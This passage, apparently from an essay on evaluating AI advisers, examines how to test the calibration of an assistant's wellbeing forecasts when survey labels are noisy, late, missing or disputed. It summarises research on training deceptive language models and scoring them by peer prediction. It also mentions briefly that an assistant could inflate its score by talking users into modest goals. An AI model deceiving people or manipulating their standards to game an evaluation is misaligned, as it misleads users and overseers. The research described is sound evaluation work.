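The second report could come from somebody else, such as a close friend. Besides the OECD's objection, such answers have a statistical problem. A friend who has heard the pharmacist say "I'm fine" for months will repeat her mistake, and their agreement will make the labels look more accurate than they are. When the two disagree, they may have different ideas of a good life, which is not an error on either side.

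Small errors in e can change the result substantially. If the true rate is 0.15 and the tester uses 0.10, the corrected share for the 90% claims is 85%, and the assistant looks overconfident. If the tester uses 0.20, the share is 97%, and the assistant looks underconfident. A developer who could choose e after seeing the surveys could therefore get the result they wanted, so the tester should decide in advance how to estimate e and report results for a range of values.

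### When the correction fails

All these corrections assume that labels are equally likely to be wrong for everyone for whom the claim is true, and equally likely to be wrong for everyone for whom it is false. Wellbeing surveys will often violate this assumption, which Hanada and Futami state more exactly as error rates that don't vary with the model's confidence.

A cut-off alone can make the rate of wrong labels vary with the assistant's confidence. Suppose the claim is that someone's life satisfaction will be 7 or more. A person whose true satisfaction is 9 will rarely answer below 7, while someone at 7 could easily answer 6. A good assistant will be more confident about the first person, so its most confident claims will have the lowest error rate. Suppose 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, and the error rate is 5% among those claims but 15% on average. Then 86%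 of those claims will be labelled true, and correcting with the average rate gives (0.86 − 0.15)/0.7, or 101%. The tester can at least see that something is wrong, because 101% is impossible. If the error rate among those claims were 25% instead, the same correction would give 79%, which is plausible, and a tester would probably conclude that the assistant is overconfident.

Error rates can also differ between groups of people. The OECD reports that people give higher answers by phone than in person, and lower answers on the web. If older users mostly choose the phone and younger users the web, older users' false answers will lean towards "better off" and younger users' will lean the other way. The tester can estimate error rates separately for each group, but this requires more repeat interviews. Low repeatability in a group also doesn't prove that its members make more errors. Hinz and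 colleagues found correlations between repeated answers ranging from 0.54 for men under 40 to 0.72 for men in their forties, and they suggest that younger people's circumstances may have changed more.

Noise in someone's first rating can also distort tests of claims that the rating will rise. If the pharmacist first answered 5 on an unusually bad day, her next answer will probably be higher even if nothing in her life has changed. An assistant that has seen the 5 can predict the rise and will get credit for foreseeing an improvement that didn't happen. One remedy is to collect two answers at the start, show the assistant only one, and measure the change from the other.

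The advice can affect the answers. Someone who sold her flat after the assistant said she was 90% likely to be better off may find it hard to admit, even to herself, that the move was a mistake. Suppose 100 people are told "90%". If 70 are really better off and say so, and 20 of the other 30 also say they are, the assistant will look perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident by 20 points. Repeat interviews won't reveal this, because people who justify a choice one week will do the same the next.

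A tester could check whether seeing the assistant's probability changes people's reports by recording it for everyone but showing it to a random half. If people with the same recorded probability report better lives when they have seen it, then seeing it has affected either their answers or their lives. The tester couldn't tell which from this experiment, because an encouraging forecast might actually make a move go better.

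An error is hardest to detect when the assistant shares it with the people it advises. Language models learn from what people write, and people may write about their own choices much as they answer surveys. If few people admit to regretting a move abroad, a model trained on their accounts will predict satisfaction, and survey answers will match that prediction even if both are wrong. Some methods for handling noisy labels would make this worse. *LWCal* (2026) gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's own predictions, which makes sense if the model is usually right and the labels are randomly wrong. With a shared bias, it would give less weight to the few people who said the move was a mistake.

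Using other forecasters in place of outcomes runs the same risk. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used surrogate scores and four similar methods to pick out the better forecasters in 14 sets of human predictions without using any outcomes. Combining only those people's forecasts was more accurate than established ways of combining forecasts. But language models trained on much the same text could agree because they all make the same mistake.

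To detect a shared bias, the tester needs evidence unlikely to have the same fault. Mood reports collected at random moments of the day might help, because someone who insists that the move was right may still record feeling lonely on most evenings. If these reports contradict the surveys, repeat interviews have probably understated the error.

### Claims about the answer itself

None of these corrections should be applied if the assistant's claim was about the survey answer itself, as in the template for the pharmacist. The assistant then has to predict the answer a person gives, including any effect of a bad evening. If 78% of the claims it makes at 78% confidence come true, it is calibrated. Correcting with e = 0.15 would raise the share of true claims to 90% and make the assistant look underconfident by 12 points. Only clerical mistakes would still need fixing, such as a 7 entered as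 a 1.

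## Scoring when outcomes come late or never

The corrections for noise require survey answers. But many people never reply to a follow-up survey, and some of the most important outcomes take years to arrive.

### People who don't reply

Suppose an assistant tells each of 1,000 people that they have an 80% chance of being better off in a year. A year later 600 reply, and 480 of them (80%) are better off. If half of the 400 who didn't reply are also better off, the total is 680 out of 1,000, or 68%. The assistant was then overconfident by 12 percentage points, but it would look perfectly calibrated if only the replies were scored.

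The tester may know something about the people who didn't reply. Suppose everyone answered a short check-in after three months, and half said they were settling in while the other half said they were struggling.

| Three-month check-in | People | Replies after a year | Better off among those who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling in | 500 | 450 | 405 (90%) |
| Struggling | 500 | 150 | 75 (50%) |

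People who were struggling replied much less often, so the survey underrepresents them. To correct for this, the tester weights each reply by one divided by the probability of replying. A reply from someone who was settling in counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 people, and one from someone who was struggling counts as 1/0.3 = 3.33. The weighted number of people who are better off is 405 × 1.11 + 75 × 3.33 = 700, or 70%.

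The correction makes the estimate less precise, raising the standard error from about 1.6 points to 2.2, because 150 replies now represent 500 people. Weighting also assumes that, within each group, people who didn't reply fared as well as people who did. Here they fared slightly worse, so the estimate is 70% rather than 68%.

A tester who makes no assumptions can report only the worst and best cases, which here are 48% and 88%. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of people didn't reply, and a larger survey with the same reply rate would not narrow it. The tester could use these bounds to reject a claim of 90%, but not to confirm the assistant's 80%. The assistant's Brier score could be from 0.11 to 0.35, so the tester can't tell whether it beat an assistant that always says "50%" and scores 0.25.

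It often makes sense to try very hard to reach a small random sample of the people who didn't reply. If the tester picks 50 of the 400 non-repliers at random, reaches all of them by phone and finds that 25 are better off, the overall estimate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, with a standard error of about 3 points. The main weakness is that people tend to give higher answers by phone.

Dropout can change a study's conclusions. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compared Germans' forecasts of their own life satisfaction with the answers they gave five years later, then repeated the analysis on different samples. Dropout did not explain the errors people made after being widowed, losing a job, becoming disabled or marrying. The results for separation and divorce depended on the sample, so the paper found no consistent error in either direction.

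### Early measurements in place of late ones

A proxy outcome is an early measurement that a tester uses in place of a later one that matters more. For example, the pharmacist's life satisfaction after three months in the new job might stand in for her satisfaction after five years.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains when researchers can use early measurements to estimate the long-term effect of a treatment, such as a training course. The method combines two data sets. The first, usually an experiment, records who received the treatment and everyone's early outcomes. The second records early and late outcomes for other people, but not who was treated. Researchers use the second data set to calculate the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome for people with given early outcomes and backgrounds. The treatment's effect on this index is the estimate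 of its long-term effect.

Suppose that, in the second data set, each extra point of life satisfaction at three months predicts 0.5 extra points after five years, and each extra point of job satisfaction predicts another 0.1. If changing jobs in an experiment raises life satisfaction by 0.4 points and job satisfaction by 1.0 points at three months, the estimated five-year effect on life satisfaction is 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.3 points.

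The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Athey and colleagues mention that smaller school classes may raise adult earnings through skills that test scores miss.
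- **Comparability:** people with the same early outcomes and background have the same distribution of late outcomes in both data sets.

Researchers can't test surrogacy with these two data sets, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome. So Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training experiment that had run for nine years at four sites. They hid the late outcomes at one site, Riverside, and who had received training at the other three. Data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of early measures that have worked for particular kinds of programme. A tester would want a similar result for job changes and life satisfaction before relying on a three-month survey.

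Proxies can also penalise an assistant for correctly predicting changes that happen after the proxy is measured. Suppose that 80% of people who rate their lives 7 or more at three months are satisfied after five years, compared with 40% of everyone else. If three-quarters of the assistant's users give a 7 or more at three months, the proxy estimate is that 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% will be satisfied. But the assistant may know that some employers promote most of their staff in the fourth year. If it correctly says "80%" to people joining those employers and "60%" to the rest, and both groups give the same ratings at three months, the proxy estimate will be 70% for both, and each forecast will look wrong by 10 percentage points.

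### How adaptation breaks a proxy

People get used to new circumstances, so an early survey may record a reaction that doesn't last. In *How Job Changes Affect People's Lives*, Chadi and Hetschko (2021) found that German workers who resigned and joined a new employer were more satisfied with their lives at first, but this gain declined within two years. A London School of Economics blog post, *Changing jobs does not necessarily bring you happiness*, reports that life satisfaction returns to its earlier level within a year. It also reports that job satisfaction falls before people quit, which makes the first months in a new job look better by comparison.

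A surrogate index can allow for this pattern if researchers build it from people who recently changed jobs. An index built from the general population would violate comparability. Someone who has rated her life 8 for years will probably still rate it 8 in five years, while someone who gives an 8 in her second month at a new company may not.

Even an index built from recent job changers might not fit people who changed jobs because an AI advised it. Chadi and Hetschko found no significant rise in life satisfaction among workers who changed jobs because their workplace had closed. People who follow an assistant's recommendation may fall between these workers and those who had already decided to leave. The workers whose workplace had closed also became less satisfied with their free time, but the decline was statistically significant only in the second year. A survey in the first few months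 could easily miss a decline like that.

Online platforms face a similar problem because they test changes for days or weeks but care about effects over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from platforms and universities. Participants largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions, and that it is often hard to find a better proxy than an early measurement of the outcome itself. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

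The exceptions are relevant to advice, though. When YouTube gave lower rankings to videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Advice that people enjoy hearing but later regret could show the opposite pattern, with better results at first and worse results later.

A calibration test depends on how many people end up better off, so a proxy has to get the size of an effect right as well as its direction. A Pinterest experiment raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. Testers can use a three-month survey to refute a claim about three months, but they can't use it to confirm a claim about five years without assumptions that only five-year data can check. A tester who uses a proxy should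 therefore follow at least a random sample of users for the full period.

### Testing on the past

Another way to avoid waiting is to use a panel survey, which questions the same people year after year. The tester shows the assistant someone's answers up to 1999, asks for the probability that she will be more satisfied in 2004, and then looks up her 2004 answer.

Odermatt and Stutzer tested people's own forecasts in a similar way, using German panel data from 1991 to 2004. Recently widowed people underestimated their life satisfaction five years later by an average of 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 10. People who had recently lost a job or become disabled were also too pessimistic, and newly married people were too optimistic. Those who were still widowed or disabled five years later had made similar errors, so unforeseen remarriage or recovery can't fully explain the pessimism. They seem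 to have underestimated how far they would adapt. An assistant that learned from people's expectations might repeat these mistakes, and a panel test could reveal them.

The benchmark of public events that Wang and colleagues released in October 2026 is a good model for such a test. Its 287 yes-or-no questions are asked as if on 1 July 2026, about events whose outcomes are now known. Fixed rules set the numerical thresholds using only earlier data, so the results couldn't affect them. Models could search an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before that date. They could also search the live web, where a date filter isn't enough because an old page may contain newer text. A separate model therefore checked each page for later information, without seeing the question or the answer, and withheld 16% of the pages.

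A tester using panel data needs similar rules. The assistant must not see anything recorded after the forecast date, and the tester should choose the people and write the claims without looking at later answers. Selecting only people who stayed in the survey until 2004 would bring back the dropout problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully meet this standard because some of their questions were written with the outcomes visible.

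The assistant may also have learned the answers in training, and hiding documents can't prevent that. Its training data may include studies of the German panel which found that the boost from a new job fades. The data will also cover recessions that nobody in the survey could foresee. If the survey files were included, the assistant might even have memorized individual answers.

To keep models from having seen the outcomes in training, Wang and colleagues set the forecast date after each model's training data ends, although they had to estimate that end date for several models. They also ran every model without search tools. On their scale, always answering "50%" scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The best model without search scored 55, so none appeared to have had access to the outcomes.

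This rule removes much of the time saved when outcomes are slow. Half of the benchmark's questions covered periods of about two months or less. If a model's training data ends in June 2026, a clean test of its five-year claims can't finish before the middle of 2031. Tests on older panels are still useful for rejecting a model, because one that does badly even though it may have seen the answers probably can't be trusted on new cases. If the model does well, the tester can't tell how much of that is memory. If it does much worse on surveys collected after its training, that would suggest memory helped.

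### Coherence checks

Some tests don't need outcomes. If an assistant gives a 70% chance that the pharmacist's rating will rise and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it won't, the two figures add up to 120%, so they can't both be right.

If an assistant's probabilities for an outcome and its opposite don't add up to 100%, a tester can reject calibration without any survey replies. Suppose the assistant gives everyone in a large group a 70% chance that their rating will rise and a 50% chance that it won't. If 70% of the ratings rise, the first set of claims is calibrated, but the second is off by 20 points because only 30% didn't rise. If 60% rise, each set is off by 10 points. At least one set will be off by 10 points or more, whatever share of the ratings rises.

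Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, call this the negation check and add two others:

- **Partition:** if exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities must add up to 100%. For the pharmacist, these could be a higher, an equal and a lower rating.
- **Nesting:** an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. A fall of three points or more can't be more likely than a fall of one point or more.

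They applied these checks to a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1, which searched for evidence before answering. Its average squared error on the negation check was 0.047, the same as if every pair of probabilities added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. On sets of three or more outcomes, the error was equivalent to the total missing 100% by about 47 points.

Making forecasts coherent doesn't always make them more accurate. The simplest repair for the pharmacist's 70% and 50% is to take 10 points off each, giving 60% and 40%. This improves the total Brier score for the two claims by 0.02, whether or not her rating rises. But if it does rise, the forecast she asked for gets worse, because 70% was closer to the truth than 60%. In one comparison by Yuan and colleagues, a language model's revisions removed every violation but made the forecasts' Brier score 4% worse. Their own method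 trained a model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. It improved the Brier score by 9% and cut violations by 82–90%.

A coherence check can show that some of an assistant's probabilities are wrong, but not which ones, and passing it is weak evidence of calibration. An assistant that always gives a 99% chance that someone's wellbeing will rise and a 1% chance that it won't passes the negation check every time, regardless of how often wellbeing rises.

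### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, rewards people for honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can verify. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose a survey asks people whether they are glad they changed jobs. Everyone predicts that 85% will say yes and 15% will say no, but 30% actually say no. Answering "no" then scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and answering "yes" scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. A second part of the score rewards people for accurately predicting the share who give each answer.

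The method relies on people treating their own feelings as evidence about others. Someone who regrets her move will tend to think regret is more common than other people realise, so she should expect "no" to be surprisingly common. Prelec showed that when the group is large and everyone starts from the same beliefs, answering honestly is each person's best strategy as long as the others are honest too.

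A tester could use this scoring to encourage people to admit regret in a follow-up survey, although it would probably be hard to explain to them. It wouldn't help with people who have convinced themselves that a bad move was a good one, because their answers are already honest. The scores can show that people misjudge how common regret is, but they can't confirm that anyone's answer is true.

### Peer prediction with language models

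Peer prediction methods score people's answers against one another instead of against outcomes. One such method uses the surrogate scoring rules described earlier, which correct for noisy labels, but replaces the labels with other people's forecasts. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models.

Their method uses a small model, called the expert, to predict what a participating model will answer. The expert first estimates the probability of this answer without help, then again after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the rise in the logarithm of the probability:

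score = ln(probability after reading the answer) − ln(probability before)

If reading the answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the participant scores ln 2 = 0.69, and if it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69. The participants take turns in each role, so every answer gets a score. The idea is that a model that understands a question can help predict both right answers and common mistakes, while a misleading answer makes predictions worse.

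Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning no model gains by deviating alone. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. When beliefs differ, the result holds approximately if there are enough varied participants and experts.

They tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields. In one experiment, they made a model with 8 billion parameters less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

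The method was most useful when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Judges that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size, while peer prediction worked with size gaps of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it reads, and misleading answers make its predictions worse.

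The results were weaker in the fields closest to wellbeing. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across fields. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.66 in science and technical fields overall, but 0.33 in other fields. In the humanities it was 0.02. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' prior beliefs may differ less on scientific subjects.

The method can also fail when many participants are deceptive. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, but someone testing long-term wellbeing claims may not have such questions.

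A low score is a reason to suspect an answer, but an answer can score high and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues, whose 2019 study used peer scores to find good human forecasters, note that in theory such scores are linked to accuracy only under certain conditions. Qiu and colleagues' method gives a relative ranking, so even when it works, a developer can't use it to find out that claims made at 80% confidence come true only 65% of the time.

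### Coherent, in agreement and wrong

Suppose three assistants advise the same 1,000 people about changing jobs. Half mention that the new job pays more. All three assistants tell this half that they have a 90% chance of being better off, and tell the other half 60%. In fact the pay makes no difference, and 60% of each half end up better off.

The assistants can pass every coherence check by giving a 10% or 40% chance that a person will not be better off and keeping their other probabilities consistent with that. They also do well at peer prediction. An expert gives each of the two possible answers a 50% chance before reading anything, but can predict the other two assistants' answers with certainty after reading one. The assistant whose answer was read therefore scores ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 each time. Yet all three assistants are overconfident by 30 points for half of the people they advise.

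A fourth assistant that correctly tells everyone "60%" would score zero, because its answer never helps the expert predict what the others will say. Anyone who chose among the four by peer prediction would reject the only calibrated one.

Something similar happened in the forecasting benchmark. Wang and colleagues asked eight models whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. With or without search, every model put the chance between 72% and 99%. The searches found an industry consensus well above that figure of $56.6 million. The film earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast.

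## Scoring when people disagree about what is good for someone

Once *Moana* opened, its box office figures showed which forecasters had been wrong. But people can still disagree about some claims about wellbeing even when they know all the facts. Suppose a tester gives 100 people a full account of the pharmacist's first year at the drug company and asks whether the move was good for her. Seventy say yes and thirty say no. How confident a calibrated assistant should have been depends on why the thirty said no.

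### Three kinds of disagreement

Raters may disagree about the facts. For example, one assumes the pharmacist still sees her old friends every month, and another assumes she has lost touch with them. More information about her would settle this.

Raters who agree on the facts and the standard may still apply the standard differently. Suppose two of them think a move is good for someone if it gets her what she wants. The pharmacist wanted a better career and wanted to stay close to her friends, and she got only the career. The raters have to judge which she wanted more, and they may not be able to tell from her account.

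Finally, raters may hold different standards, like the pharmacist's brother and her oldest friend.

A tester can roughly identify the kind of disagreement by changing the raters' instructions. All raters get the same facts, but a random half judges the move only by the pharmacist's satisfaction with her life, and the other half only by her daily mood. If 95% of the first half and 10% of the second say the move was good for her, the original 70–30 split mostly reflected how many raters had each standard in mind. If both halves still split 70–30, the raters probably disagree about how to apply the standards. Random slips also cause some disagreement, which requires the corrections for noise.

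Raters can disagree with each other even when each is fairly confident. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had people judge whether a statement followed from a text or a picture, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence was highest where everyone agreed, but it stayed fairly high where raters split. The paper suggests that such splits can reflect competing interpretations that people hold with confidence.

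Professional philosophers don't agree on a standard either. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 77% of the 1,785 philosophers surveyed in 2020 would not enter a machine that gave them only pleasant illusions, while 13% would. This is some evidence that most of them reject hedonism, though a hedonist might also refuse for the sake of other people. They split almost evenly on whether the meaning of life is subjective (33%) or objective (32%), and another 16% said that life has no meaning. A tester therefore can't justify choosing one wellbeing standard by citing expert consensus.

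### Why majority votes mislead

Testers often reduce several raters' answers to one label by majority vote. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims that something is beneficial, each with 70% confidence, and 70% of a large panel agrees with each one. The majority vote will label all 1,000 claims correct, so the assistant will look underconfident by 30 points.

| Stated confidence | Brier score against the vote | Brier score against individual raters |
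|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 |

The assistant that says "100%" gets the lower, and therefore better, score against the voted labels, but the one that says "70%" does better against the individual raters' answers. Training a model on voted labels pushes it towards certainty about cases where three in ten people disagree with the majority.

The majority-vote label also depends on the size of the panel. If 70% of people would say "beneficial", a panel of three has a 78% chance of voting "beneficial", a panel of five has an 84% chance, and a panel of 101 is almost certain to. The confidence that looks calibrated therefore depends on how many raters the tester hired, even though the case is the same.

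Majority voting makes sense for some disagreements about facts. Suppose each of five raters has a 70% chance of being right, they make their mistakes independently, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. If they vote 4–1, the majority is about 93% likely to be right, so an assistant's confidence should be higher than the 80% share of votes. But if four raters use one standard and the fifth uses another, the vote shows only which standard is more popular on the panel.

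### Comparing confidence with the raters' shares

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging a model against the rater distribution, the shares of raters who would give each label to a case. A model that always predicts these shares exactly should count as perfectly calibrated, but it scores badly on expected calibration error (ECE) when the correct label is decided by vote. Its top answer always matches the vote, so its accuracy is 100%, while its average confidence is lower because raters disagree.

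They demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a data set in which 100 people judged whether the first sentence in each pair makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. The pairs were chosen because they had divided an earlier panel of five. A hypothetical model whose probabilities exactly matched the share of raters who chose each answer had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task.

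In place of ECE, Baan and colleagues measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the raters' shares:

distance = ½ × Σ |model's probability for a label − share of raters who chose it|

Suppose 60% of raters say the pharmacist is better off, 25% say the move made no difference and 15% say she is worse off. If the assistant gives these answers probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20. Each case gets its own score, so the tester doesn't have to sort claims into bins. Baan and colleagues also propose a measure that compares the model's uncertainty with the amount of disagreement among raters. It is less strict, because an assistant that predicts 30–70 when raters split 70–30 matches the amount of disagreement but favours the minority answer.

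How well temperature scaling appeared to work depended on the measure. This correction uses a single constant T to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but it reduced the average distance from the raters' shares only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer cases matched the shares almost exactly than before.

The distance requires many raters per case. If the true split is 70–30, even an assistant that reported exactly that split would appear to be off by about 4 points on average with 100 raters, and by about 17 points with five. Baan and colleagues list being a proper scoring rule as an advantage of the distance, but it is proper only if the tester knows the true shares. With one rater per case, the distance becomes the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. With five raters and a true share of 70%, an assistant gets the best expected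 distance by reporting 80%. The Brier score avoids this problem if the tester scores the assistant against each rater's answer separately and averages the results.

### What recalibration on votes does

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, explain why temperature scaling, a standard correction for miscalibrated confidence, goes wrong when people disagree and it is fitted to their majority vote. Suppose a model puts 85% on an answer that 70% of raters give. The majority label always matches that answer, so raising the model's confidence always improves the fit to the majority labels. Fitting the individual raters' answers would instead require lowering its confidence to 70%. Temperature scaling adjusts every case with the same parameter, T, so disputed cases like this one shift T in the wrong direction for the whole data set.

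Tao and colleagues prove that if the model was already more confident on the disputed cases than the raters' shares justify, T ends up too low and leaves the model too confident. They also prove that the error on individual cases never shrinks as disagreement grows. The second proof assumes that the model is about equally confident about disputed and undisputed cases, and that the majority's share falls as disagreement rises.

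Tao and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy experiment with three generated clusters of points. Raters all agree on the labels of two clusters and split 70–30 on the third. Temperature scaling on voted labels reduced the ECE against the votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against individual raters from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which makes a model more confident. Two other standard methods did about as badly. With all three methods, a tester who looked only at the voted labels would have reported an improvement.

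Tao and colleagues then used four benchmarks: small photographs of animals and vehicles, ChaosNLI, and two sets of skin-lesion images for which they simulated the raters. None of the four is about wellbeing. The table gives the ECE against individual raters for one model on each of the two benchmarks with real raters.

| Labels used for temperature scaling | Photographs | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
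| No scaling | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Majority votes | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| One random rater per case | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| All raters' shares | 1.5% | 3.2% |

Temperature scaling on the votes helped here, unlike in the toy experiment, because the models started out so overconfident that even fitting to the wrong target improved their calibration. But it left about three times as much error as scaling on the raters' shares. A more flexible correction fitted to the votes did slightly worse than temperature scaling, which suggests that the remaining error came from the labels rather than the method.

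In the third row, scoring against one randomly chosen rater per case worked about as well as scoring against the full shares. A tester who only wants calibration against individual raters can therefore ask one person about each of 5,000 cases instead of asking five people about each of 1,000.

However, an assistant can pass this test without distinguishing disputed cases from clear ones. Suppose half the cases divide raters 90–10 and the other half 50–50, and the assistant gives "70%" for all of them. Its ECE is zero, but every answer is 20 points away from the raters' share. A tester needs some cases with many raters to detect this.

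### Whether models are less confident when people disagree

*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) tested how two 8-billion-parameter models judged whether texts were sarcastic, emotionally positive or offensive. Three to six people had labelled each text. Before training, the correlation between the models' probabilities and the share of raters who chose each label ranged from 0.20 to 0.66, depending on the model and the task. Rewarding the models for matching those shares and for explaining why people might disagree raised the correlation to between 0.70 and 0.79.

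The correlation also rises when a model picks the majority's label more often, so the average distance between the model's probabilities and the raters' shares is more informative. For Llama 3.1 on sarcasm, this distance was 0.39 before training, 0.31 after training on majority labels and 0.13 after training on disagreement. Training on majority labels also pushed many probabilities close to 0 or 1.

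Training the models on disagreement in one subject didn't carry over well to others. After training on emotion, the other model, Qwen 3, had a correlation of 0.36 on sarcasm, compared with 0.34 without training, although its average distance fell from 0.42 to 0.30. After training on sarcasm, its correlation on offensiveness fell. Training a model on disputes about sarcasm may therefore do little to improve its judgment of disputes about careers.

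*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, September 2026) found that none of the six models it checked was less confident about the politeness of a written request when people disagreed more about it. Five people had scored each of the 498 requests. The correlations between confidence and disagreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, and only two were statistically significant. Both were for Claude models, which were slightly more confident about disputed requests. One of these, Claude Opus 5, was about as accurate on disputed requests as on the others when scored against a single official label, so a calibration test using that label would not reward it for expressing more doubt about disputed requests.

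In educational marking, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found the opposite. All three small models it tested were less confident when human markers split than when they were unanimous. Average confidence fell from 91% to 83% for Claude Haiku and from 82% to 77% for GPT Nano, but only from 99% to 98% for Gemini Lite. Markers usually share a marking scheme, so a split may mean that an answer is hard to mark, whereas people may disagree about politeness because they have different ideas of what is polite. That could explain the different results, but the studies also used different models and measures.

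Training a classifier on the share of raters who chose each label doesn't always make it less confident when people disagree. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained hate speech classifiers this way, using up to five raters per post, but the classifiers often stayed confident about posts that divided people. They propose adding a second model that estimates how the crowd would split, and having the classifier answer only if its own probabilities are close to that estimate.

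A tester might save money by having a model generate the raters' shares. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) checked model-generated labels for images that blend two handwritten digits. When people relabelled the images, their most common answer differed from the model's for about a third. If a model's estimates of human disagreement can be that far off for digits, a tester should be wary of simulated opinions about the pharmacist's life.

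### Knowing opinion and knowing what is good

An assistant that matches the raters perfectly knows what people think about a case. If it says that 70% of people would call a woman's move good for her, a tester can settle that by asking more people. But the claim that there is a 70% chance the move was good for her is about her wellbeing rather than people's opinions, so it could be false even if every rater believed it.

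The share also depends on whom the tester asks. Among retired people, 55% might say the move was good for the pharmacist, compared with 85% of recent graduates. If the tester switched panels, an assistant would have to change its answer to stay calibrated, although nothing about the pharmacist's life had changed. In 1950, most raters in many countries would probably have said that a woman was better off giving up her career when she married, and an assistant that predicted the size of that majority exactly would have scored very well.

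Raters' opinions are evidence about wellbeing, and arguably the best we have. Philosophers also test theories of wellbeing against people's judgments about cases, such as a life spent in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. If 99% of careful, well-informed raters from many backgrounds think that a life of constant loneliness is bad for the person living it, that is a good reason to believe it. But the share of raters who hold a view need not equal the probability that the view is correct.

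### Three responses

Suppose the assistant tells the pharmacist that if she moves, there is a 90% chance she will be more satisfied with her life in a year, a 70% chance her daily mood will be better, and a 60% chance she will have more of the goods on an objective list, such as friendship, health and knowledge.

The tester could score the claims under each standard separately. The best argument for this is that the tester can check each probability against its own standard without deciding which standard is correct. Separate scores would also show when an assistant predicts satisfaction well but mood badly. The objection is that the pharmacist has a single decision to make. If the assistant gave her a 90% chance of being more satisfied and a 20% chance of a better mood, both figures might be calibrated and she still wouldn't know whether to move. Nor does separate scoring remove every dispute,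 because raters may disagree about whether she has more of the goods on the list.

Another response is to score the claim by the person's own standard. Before the assistant gives any advice, the tester asks the pharmacist what would make the move a success for her, and a year later checks whether that happened. She has to live with the result, so it seems presumptuous to judge the advice by a stranger's idea of a good life. However, *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Plant, 2025) argues that the only theories of wellbeing on which individuals decide what makes their lives go well are life satisfaction theories and a type of desire theory that Plant considers indistinguishable from them. According to *life satisfaction theories*, a summary of the paper, he also finds it implausible that individuals decide this.

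People's standards also change. The pharmacist might say in January that her career matters most and a year later that she was foolish to think so. If the tester scores the claim by her January standard, the move may count as a success even though she regrets it. Using her later standard has a different problem, because the move may have shaped it. Someone who has learned to expect little from life may also set a standard that almost any job would meet. An assistant could even improve its score by talking people into modest goals, so the tester should record the standard before the conversation starts.

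The third response is to weight the standards. With weights of 0.5 for life satisfaction, 0.3 for mood and 0.2 for the objective list, the combined figure is

0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 78%.

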